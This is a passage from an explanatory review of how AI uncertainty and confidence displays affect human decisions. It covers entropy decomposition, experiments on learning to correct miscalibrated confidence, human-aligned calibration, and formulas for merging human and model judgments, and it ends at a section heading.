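Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the two terms follow from the choice of penalty for forecasts, so they do not need to satisfy a list of intuitive requirements. Log loss gives average entropy and mutual information, and squared error gives a different pair. The table applies this to the disagreeing models. Its last row does the same subtraction for the chance of a wrong prediction, a case their theorem does not cover.

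| Penalty | Total uncertainty | Average within members | Due to disagreement | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |
| Wrong prediction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% |

This answers the objection that the terms are arbitrary, but it also means that there is no single percentage of the uncertainty that comes from the model. The right split between data and model depends on the decision, which is close to what Bickford Smith and colleagues argue.

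According to Alamri and colleagues, the meaning of disagreement among models also depends on how the developer uses them. If the developer will deploy one model and does not know which is best, disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If the developer deploys the average of all the models, there is no such choice, and the disagreement becomes part of the average's entropy. Alamri and colleagues also cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who defend the distinction between data and model uncertainty and attribute its problems to the current mathematical frameworks.

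Haußmann and colleagues accept that the boundary between uncertainty from the data and uncertainty from the model often depends on the model. The roll of a die is random for a model that omits the details of the throw, but a model that included them could in principle predict it. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard physics treats as random however detailed the model is.

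Bickford Smith and colleagues, who are critics of mutual information, report that it works better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next when training a model. They suggest that it tracks how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters better than it tracks the long-run fall in uncertainty. This finding helps developers collect data, but it does not show that mutual information helps a doctor make a decision about a particular patient.

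### Low entropy on unfamiliar inputs

The derivation by Alamri and colleagues contains a third term, the gap between the ensemble's average prediction and the true probabilities. Nobody can calculate this gap from the models alone, and it can be large even when both entropy terms are close to zero.

Output entropy can be low even when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier learns a boundary between labels, and its probabilities often become more extreme further from that boundary, even where there were no training examples. Suppose a model with two labels is trained on measurements between −2 and 2, and its odds for one label are e^(2x), where x is the measurement. At x = 1, the probability of that label is 0.88 and the entropy is 0.53 bits. At x = 10, far outside the training data, the entropy is practically zero.

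*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings from earlier research about softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues, for example, call the entropy of these probabilities "inherently inappropriate" for capturing epistemic uncertainty.

In practice, entropy carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports tests of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then shown images from two other collections, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With standard training, entropy separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.86 for CIFAR-100 and 0.88 for SVHN. An AUROC of 0.86 means that when a CIFAR-100 image was paired at random with a familiar one, the CIFAR-100 image had lower entropy about one time in seven. A new training method raised the AUROC to 0.87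 for CIFAR-100 and 0.95 for SVHN.

Splitting the entropy into data and model uncertainty cannot reveal a confident mistake that all ensemble members share. Neither part can be negative, so if the total is 0.05 bits, the mutual information, which measures model uncertainty, is at most 0.05 bits. An ensemble helps with an unfamiliar input only if its members disagree about it, and Haußmann and colleagues caution that only some methods report more uncertainty on such inputs.

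Wimmer and colleagues trained models to classify rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both of the methods they tried. One method, which estimates uncertainty from a single trained network, attributed almost all of the increase to epistemic uncertainty, while the other, an ensemble, divided it between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The single-network method also gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble, so a display could show very different uncertainty for the same polygon depending on the method used.

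### What a display can truthfully claim

The safest wording describes the models' outputs without explaining them, for example "The models disagree about this patient" or "All the models put the chance close to 50%". Neither statement justifies telling a doctor that the outcome is random or that more data would settle it. Young's networks agreed on a hedged prediction even though the missing information existed and could have been collected.

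Telling the doctor that "the training data contain few similar patients" would probably be more useful, since it gives her a reason to trust her own experience, but the entropy split cannot show that this is true. The developer would need to check separately how densely the training data cover patients like this one, and have evidence that the measure of similarity is medically relevant. Without that check, a display should not present low mutual information as a sign that the case is familiar, because the value is also low when the models all confidently make the same wrong prediction about a strange case.

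## Learning to correct a misleading confidence signal

A confidence display with the wrong number can mislead people however carefully it is worded. Many AI systems overstate their confidence, and developers do not always correct this. But someone who uses the same system every day and finds out when it was right might learn to correct the number mentally. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this in *Learning to Trust*.

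### Fifty rounds with an AI that was right half the time

The researchers recruited 200 people online. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the truth. Every colour had the same number of dots, so looking harder did not help. The simulated AI was right half of the time, so someone who always accepted its answer would score 50% and could do better only by working out what the confidence scores meant.

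Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI. The second and third columns of the table give each version's median confidence, calculated from the published settings.

| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
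| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People in all four groups improved. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong, and people who worked with it did worse than chance at first because they trusted its high confidence scores. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were right more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, and 44% of the reversed group did not meet this threshold, compared with under 15% of the others.

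The standard group had almost as much to learn as the overconfident and underconfident groups, because even the standard AI was not calibrated in the usual sense. According to the published settings, when it stated 60% confidence, its answers were right about 96% of the time.

### A model of how people adjust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for how a person converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into a perceived chance that the AI is right, v:

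log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

The logarithms are log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The term b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every confidence level. The term w is sensitivity, or how strongly perceived accuracy responds to stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with a negative w trusts the AI less when it is more confident, as the reversed version required.

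After each round, the person compares what they expected with what happened. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the prediction error is g − v, and both terms change in proportion to it:

new b = b + α · (g − v)

new w = w + β · (g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β determine how much one surprise changes each term. They vary from person to person, and each has separate values for rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong.

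On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a stated 70% to mean about a 77% chance that the AI was right. If the overconfident AI states 70% and is wrong, the prediction error is −0.77. With the average learning rates after a wrong answer in the overconfident-AI group (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), b falls to 0.25 and w to 0.66. The next time the AI states 70%, the person takes it to mean about 69%.

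After 50 rounds, average trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, and average sensitivity in the three non-reversed groups had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. At these values, people expect the overconfident AI to be right only when it states more than about 66% confidence. The best cutoff was about 75%, so people had made most but not all of the correction. Trust in the underconfident AI rose to 2.5, which puts the cutoff at about 29%, close to the best value of 25%.

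In the reversed group, learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, while non-learners ended at 0.01. On average, the non-learners had stopped using the scores rather than continuing to trust high ones. Their learning rates for sensitivity were far lower than the learners' (0.015 compared with 0.50 after a wrong answer), but their learning rates for baseline trust were similar.

The formula's predictions matched 75% of individual decisions. The formula can describe only people whose trust steadily rises or falls as the AI's confidence increases, so it cannot represent someone who has learned that an AI is reliable when its confidence is very high or very low but not in between.

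### Why learning may be slower at work

Participants always learned the truth within seconds, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such feedback can matter. In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with an AI that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On a fifth question, it argued against an answer that the student had confidently got right. Students who had received the correct answer after each conversation gave in 67% of the time if the AI had been right before and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference. The AI offered arguments instead of confidence scores, so the result applies only indirectly to confidence signals. But feedback at work often has the faults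 that the paper lists: it may come late, have several possible causes or never come.

Useful surprises are also rarer with an accurate model. An AI that is right half the time makes about 25 mistakes in 50 rounds, whereas one that is right 95% of the time makes two or three. A person would need many more rounds with the more accurate AI to learn which of its confident answers to doubt.

The scores in the experiment were also unusually informative. They separated right answers from wrong ones well enough that a perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. If the AUROC were 0.76, a perfect observer would be correct only about 69% of the time, and people would learn less about what the scores mean from each piece of feedback. Real signals can be even weaker. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that in some of its datasets, the AI gave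 much the same confidence to right and wrong answers.

Finally, participants had no knowledge of their own to contribute. A radiologist or loan officer has to decide whether the model is more likely to be right than they are, which takes more than knowing what its scores mean.

### How a less accurate model can make the better team

A person who learns to correct a confidence score, like a developer who rescales it, cannot add a distinction that the score does not contain. Li and Steyvers's earlier analysis, which showed that discrimination can matter more than accuracy, gives a formula for how much a team loses when the distinction is missing. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term from research on how well people know what they know.

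Suppose the person working alone is right with probability h and the AI with probability a. Let d be the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured on the log-odds scale in standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the person follows the AI only when it is more likely to be right than they are, joint accuracy is

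h · [a · Φ(r) + (1 − a) · Φ(r + d)] + a · [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit h − logit a)/d − d/2, and logit p means log(p/(1 − p)). The first part covers the cases in which the AI's confidence is too low and the person decides alone. The second covers the cases in which the person follows the AI and it is right.

Li and Steyvers compared five simulated AIs in an experiment with 110 people. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to each group's accuracy before the group saw any advice.

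| AI's accuracy | AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was the least accurate of the five, yet people did significantly better with it than with any of the first three, because its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. If the separation were perfect, then in 100 cases a person would follow the AI's 55 right answers and decide the other 45 alone, getting 57% of those, or about 26, right, for a total of 81. The slight imperfection lowers the formula's figure to 78. With the AI in the first row, the person cannot tell which 34 of the 100 answers are wrong and can do no better than accept all of them.

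The count assumes the person is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others. That was reasonable here because the researchers simulated the AI's mistakes. In the Serengeti photographs described earlier, people and the model tended to fail on the same images, so such a team would gain less. Each group also had only 21 to 23 people.

Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. When Li and Steyvers examined 102 variants of language models on a reading-comprehension test, the more accurate ones usually had higher AUROC too (a correlation of 0.84). According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, this may be partly because better discrimination can be a by-product of being better at the task.

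### When two calibrated judgments mislead

Li and Steyvers's formula assumes that the person knows how to weigh the AI's confidence against their own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a sensible way of weighing them can fail even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Confidence here means the probability of a particular outcome, such as a patient benefiting from a treatment. The paper calls a decision-maker rational if greater confidence, whether the person's or the model's, never makes them less inclined to act.

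A smaller version of the example in their proof has 450 patients. The doctor and the model each put the chance of benefit at either 40% or 60%.

| Doctor | Model | Patients | Patients who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 60% | 40% | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| 40% | 60% | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| 60% | 60% | 50 | 10 (20%) |

The model is calibrated. Of the 300 patients it gives a 40% chance of benefiting, 120 benefit, and of the 150 it gives a 60% chance, 90 do. The doctor is calibrated in the same way. But among the patients both put at 60%, only one in five benefits.

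If needless treatment and missed treatment are equally bad, the best policy is to treat only when the two estimates disagree, which is right for 360 patients (80%). No rational doctor would do this, because it means withholding treatment when both estimates are high. A rational doctor does best by treating whenever at least one estimate is 60%, which is right for 330 patients (73%). Following either estimate alone is right for 270 (60%), but treating only when both are 60% is right for 210 (47%).

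Calibration allows this because it averages over everyone to whom the model gives the same score, whatever the doctor thinks of them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further condition, human alignment. If h and b are the person's and the model's confidence in the outcome, then

P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Under this condition, if the doctor and the model are both at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the outcome must be at least as common in the first group. The table violates the condition because benefit falls from 80% to 20% when the doctor's confidence rises from 40% to 60% and the model's stays at 60%. When the condition holds, some rational policy is also the best possible policy.

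A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would show 20% whenever the two original estimates agree and 80% whenever they differ, and the doctor could safely trust the higher figure. But the system would have to ask for the doctor's estimate before showing its own, because people's confidence in their own answers can shift towards the AI's, an effect that *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines. It would also need past cases at every level of the doctor's confidence.

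### Testing alignment with a card game

The 2023 paper also examined records of people doing four tasks with an AI's advice, such as identifying cities and detecting sarcasm. People with advice discriminated better than the AI alone only in the best-aligned task, identifying cities. But better alignment did not always go with better performance relative to the AI. In the worst-aligned task, guessing incomes from census data, people with advice almost equalled the AI (79.9% against 80.0%, measured by the area under the curve), while in a better-aligned task about paintings they fell well short of it (82.0% against 86.7%). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urged caution because the comparison was between different tasks.

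Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then recruited 703 people for a single-task experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess. About 100 people played in each of four groups, and the other 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI.

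Three groups had the same calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. In the poorly aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure suggested, the game tended to show extra black cards, and vice versa. A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw an unbiased selection. The largest violation of the alignment condition was 0.20 in the first group, 0.10 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

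When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. When the first guess was already the best, they kept it one or two points less often. Better calibration cannot explain the advantage, since Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the smallest calibration error of the three groups in the poorly aligned one.

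The 15-point gap probably overstates how much better AI alignment would help, because the groups differed in what the players knew, not in what the AI showed. In the poorly aligned group, the cards moved players' guesses closer to the AI's figure, so the AI less often disagreed with a bad guess. The theory doesn't explain the gap, because it sets an upper limit on how well a rational player can do, and that limit was almost the same in every group.

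The fourth group, a fairer test, saw the same kind of cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI for each level of player confidence. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended on the best guess about two percentage points more often, whether or not they had started with it. The evidence for this improvement was strong when they had started with the best guess and weak when they hadn't.

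Alignment might matter more over many decisions, because it gives people a simpler rule to learn. With four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, someone who can assume nothing must learn about 40 combinations. Under perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cutoffs, one for each level of their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that in the worst case, the total loss while learning over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(H·B·T), where H and B are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep this loss to about √(H·T·log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI levels. The paper also tests learning algorithms on the records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed the outcome becomes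 more likely as the AI's confidence rises learned faster in every case except the census task. Whether people would also learn faster is untested, but the reversed group's difficulties suggest that they struggle with rules that contradict this assumption.

### Confidence scores instead of entropy

The experiments by Li and Steyvers and by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used confidence scores, and none of the studies above tested an entropy display. Entropy rises as confidence falls, so people who mistook it for a reliability score would start out like the reversed group. A label such as "uncertainty" should prevent most of this confusion.

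With two labels, entropy also does not show which one the model considers more likely, and human alignment depends on that information. In the example of the 450 patients, the model's estimates of 40% and 60% both have an entropy of 0.97 bits. A doctor who saw only the entropy would see the same number for every patient, so no amount of feedback could teach her to use it to tell patients apart.

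## Noisy photographs: combining human and machine judgments by formula

A person who sees a model's confidence still has to decide how much weight to give it, and many participants in the experiments above did this badly. Alternatively, the person and the model can judge each case separately, and a formula can merge the two judgments. Nobody then has to interpret a confidence score, but the formula requires a measure of how reliable each judge is.

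### Multiplying two kinds of evidence

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, proposed a rule for merging a person's label with a model's label distribution. For each possible label, the rule multiplies the model's probability by the chance that the person would have given their answer if that label were true. It then divides the products by their total so that they sum to one:

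P(label j | person says i, model) = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ mₖ

Here mⱼ is the model's calibrated probability for label j, and φᵢⱼ is the share of cases with true label j that the person labels i. These shares form the person's confusion matrix, which developers estimate from past cases with known labels. The formula is Bayes' rule with one added assumption, conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true label, the person's answer does not help predict the model's probabilities.

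Suppose a model is unsure whether a blurred photograph shows a bear, a dog or a cat, and a person says "dog". This person has previously said "dog" for 10% of bears, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats.

| Label | Model's probability | Chance that the person says "dog" | Product | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.81 |
| Cat | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

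The model alone would have chosen "bear". The merged distribution favours "dog", and the entropy falls from 1.46 to 0.89 bits.

The calculation needs the whole label distribution, not just its entropy. If the model had given dog 0.15 and cat 0.40, its entropy would still have been 1.46 bits, but the merged probability of dog would have been only 0.49, and the entropy of the merged distribution would have risen to 1.48 bits.

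With two labels, the rule compares the person's accuracy with the model's confidence. If a person is right 80% of the time on each label and disagrees with the model, the rule follows the person unless the model's confidence is above 80%. The rule therefore overrules people too often when the model is overconfident and too rarely when it is underconfident. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by making a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its predicted labels. With very extreme probabilities, the merged error rate approached the model's, and with very flat ones it approached the person's. Calibrated probabilities gave a lower error rate than either.

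### Fewer errors than either judge

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of photographs that people had labelled online. One used the small CIFAR-10 images. The other, ImageNet-16H, used photographs of 16 kinds of everyday objects and animals, distorted by noise at four levels. The table shows error rates on the noisy photographs for VGG-19, one of the image-recognition networks they tested.

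| Noise | People | Network | Merged, using only the network's label | Merged, using its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Second | 14.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Third | 23.0% | 15.5% | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| Highest | 39.8% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 19.6% |

Combined judgments were more accurate than those of people or the network alone at every noise level, including the lowest, where the network was less accurate than people. On the CIFAR-10 images, combining people's judgments (4.6% error) with those of a network that made more than twice as many errors (11.3%) reduced the error rate to 3.8%.

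The network's probabilities helped because they showed which of its answers were doubtful. With another CIFAR-10 network, combining only the labels left the error rate at 4.7%, no better than people alone, while using the probabilities cut it to 2.8%.

A person's confidence helps too. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a more elaborate model that also uses people's ratings of their confidence as low, medium or high. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four noise levels to make 4,800 images, collected 28,997 labels from 145 people, and merged these judgments with the outputs of five networks. At the highest noise level, merging labels alone gave an accuracy of 63.6%. Adding the confidence of both people and networks, and a correction for each judge's typical errors, raised it to 74.8%. Across all noise levels, the network's confidence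 contributed most. The human ratings helped about as much as the correction for typical errors, so asking people how sure they are improves the result and takes little effort.

### When a second person would help more

Two people can also outperform one, so Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test for complementarity. A person paired with a network had to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of networks.

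The result depends on how strongly the two judges' scores correlate. The statistical model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every label, and it estimates the correlation between these scores after accounting for the true label. This latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network could therefore add more to each other's judgments than two people or two networks could.

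In the mathematical analysis, a pair's accuracy rises with a quantity r:

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

Here h and m are how many standard deviations each judge's score for the true label is above the scores for the other labels, and ρ is the latent correlation. For a single judge, r is h or m. Adding an equally good judge raises r by 20% if the correlation is 0.4, but by only 8% if it is 0.7.

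A large difference in accuracy can cancel this advantage. Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a network met the strict test only within what they call a relatively narrow band of accuracy differences. They give no single cutoff, but one can calculate the limits from their formula and the correlations they used to draw the band (0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between networks). If each person is right 80% of the time on 16 labels, the network must be right between about 63% and 96% of the time. Below that range, two people do better than the mixed pair, and above it, two networks do. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes fell below the range. If the errors of people and networks were unrelated, the lower limit would fall to about 35%.

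All five network designs date from the 2010s, and current models recognise everyday objects much more reliably. The correlation of 0.4 was measured on those networks and these photographs, so developers would need to measure it again for any current system. The formula does not depend on the kind of model. *PLACO* (2026), for example, builds on an extension of the rule by Kerrigan and colleagues that merges a model's output with labels from several people. It also takes into account the cost of each label.

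### Counting the same evidence twice

In the example above, if a second person with the same record also says "dog", the rule raises the probability from 0.81 to 0.96. This increase is justified only if the two people's errors are independent. If both were misled by the same dog-like shadow, the second answer adds little information.

Wrongly assuming that human and machine errors are independent can lead to a very large mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and a formula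 that assumes independence would overstate it almost thirteenfold.

Kerrigan and colleagues knew that their independence assumption would not hold exactly. They measured how much information the person's label and the network's label shared once the true label was known, which would be zero if the assumption held. The shared information was about 0.04 bits or less on the CIFAR-10 images, but with VGG-19 it rose from 0.12 bits at the lowest noise level to 0.31 at the highest. The rule still reduced errors at the highest level, though by less.

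*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the merged probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible predictor, and its experiments on the same noisy photographs show the same pattern. Suppose the model in the worked example already makes perfect use of everything visible in the photograph. A person who sees only the same photograph cannot add any information, so the true probability of dog is still 0.40 after they say "dog". The rule would nevertheless put it at 0.81 and replace the better guess, "bear", with "dog".

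People can make the same error in their heads. Amin and colleagues call it correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent of one's own information when the two overlap. They analyse a person who estimates a number and loses the square of the error. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If τ₀ is the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H the person's, τ_A the AI's, and λ the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, the average loss is

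1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The second term is the penalty for the overlap. The table applies the formula with τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.7. Lower numbers are better.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Both, treated as independent | Both, weighed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

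Advice from the weakest AI makes the person's judgments worse, although it contains some new information. The middle AI helps. The strongest does better alone than with a person who counts the shared evidence twice, and even a person who weighed the evidence perfectly would hardly improve on it. When less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, adding the AI always improves on the person alone, however weak the AI is. These results depend on Amin and colleagues' assumption that errors follow a bell curve, and the team has not yet measured λ in a real workplace.

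### Merging when the AI's quality is unknown

A developer who knows how the person's and the AI's errors are related can correct for the overlap, but learning this requires past cases in which the person's answer, the AI's answer and the truth are all known. Without such cases, calibration does little to prevent a bad combined prediction. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues that any non-trivial fixed rule for merging calibrated predictions can sometimes do worse than the worse of the two predictors. The 450 patients described earlier are an example. When the doctor and the model both put the chance of benefit at 60%, the product rule gives 72%, but only 20% of those patients benefit.

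In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a cautious person can do when observing the truth is expensive. A scientist can easily collect an AI's forecasts for hundreds of experiments and compare them with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out which forecasts were right. In the paper's main model, she therefore knows everything except how strongly the AI's forecasts are related to the truth. She wants a rule that beats her own judgment at every strength she considers possible.

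Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go in the opposite direction. She takes the part of the AI's forecast that her own forecast could not have predicted, and adds a small fraction of it to her estimate. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires

γ < δ · v

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variance in her own forecasts that comes from error. If only a tenth of that variance is error, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. An expert is therefore harder to help safely than a novice.

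Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the errors had a correlation of 0.96. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They then tried prompts that asked the models to argue against the obvious view or look for what others might have missed. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, the cautious rule reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. On ForecastBench, the rule hardly helped with any prompt.

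### How people do without a formula

The gains on noisy photographs contrast with what usually happens when people combine the judgments themselves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people chose among fixed options, the loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

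The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People alone scored 81% at identifying birds and reached 90% with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and reached only 69% with help, which was still below the AI's score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results.

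Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, provide a way to count the AI mistakes that people correct and the right answers they overturn. If the final decision always matches the two judgments when they agree, the combination beats the AI only when people correct more mistakes than they overturn right answers. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, there are only ten mistakes to correct and 90 right answers to overturn. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a dominance trap, in which a much stronger AI discourages people from making the corrections that would help.

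The formulas and the people in these studies mostly faced different tasks, so the results don't show that formulas always beat people. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded simulations, so their analysis could not include results calculated by merging separate judgments afterwards. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

A fairer comparison comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), in which 132 people combined the human and machine judgments themselves on the same kind of noisy photographs. Participants saw the network's probabilities as shades of green and learned the right answer after every image. They improved with all three networks tested, including one that was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to the share of images that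 either they or the network would have classified correctly alone. The researchers attribute this to the feedback, to people's skill at recognising everyday objects and to participants being asked to rate their own confidence.

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, a 2023 follow-up with 135 people, compared this display with one that showed only the network's top label. Showing the probabilities raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best network but lowered them by 23% with the worst. The worst network was also the most poorly calibrated, which may have misled people. A formula avoids part of this problem because developers can calibrate the probabilities before combining them with human judgments.

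A lack of feedback may explain some of the poor results elsewhere. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten included feedback on the right answers. Combinations tended to do better in those studies, but the evidence was tentative, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback.

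### Objections to merging by formula

The rule needs a record of each person's errors, which its developers did not have. Kerrigan and colleagues drew one label per image from many people and treated the labels as one person's. Steyvers and colleagues used one set of values for everybody because each participant had labelled only 200 images, or about 12 for each of the 16 labels. As a result, careful and careless people had the same influence. Kerrigan and colleagues found that ten labelled images could be enough for the combination to beat both the person and the network, but they started by assuming that people were about as accurate as the network.

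Rare outcomes make the records harder to collect. In the Dutch screening data, about 0.9% of examinations involved cancer, so a radiologist who has read 5,000 mammograms has seen about 45 cancers. If she found 40 of them, her true detection rate is still uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. The records must also come from judgments she made before seeing the AI's answer.

Another objection is that the formula leaves out what the person alone knows about a case. Such knowledge should make the person's errors more independent of the model's. But the formula gives every "dog" from the same person the same weight, whether they are guessing or recognise their neighbour's pet. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a single label cannot preserve all the information in the person's own set of probabilities. A confidence rating recovers some of that information, but three levels may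 not be enough to convey a decisive fact. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should be able to overrule the formula completely. Yet if people can overrule it whenever they feel sure, the result again depends on how well they judge their own knowledge.

Finally, merging makes it unclear who is responsible for the decision. Suppose the model gives bear 0.48, cat 0.42 and dog 0.10, and the person from the first example says "dog". The products are 0.048, 0.084 and 0.080, so the formula gives "cat", which neither the person nor the model chose. If the labels were diagnoses, the doctor would have to defend one she had not made. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that if people can't see how the system merges the predictions, they may lose trust and autonomy and eventually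 stop engaging with the task.

A hospital could keep the doctor responsible by showing her the merged probability as advice and letting her decide. But that probability already includes her own opinion, so if she took it as independent support for her first answer, she would count her judgment twice.

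## Giving people a shortlist of labels in place of a number

The model can rule out some labels and let the person choose among the rest, instead of merging its complete judgment with theirs. Entropy is not enough for this because it does not identify which labels remain plausible. Two photographs can have the same entropy when one could be a cat or a dog and the other a fox or a rabbit. A prediction set lists the plausible labels for each photograph.

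### Building a prediction set

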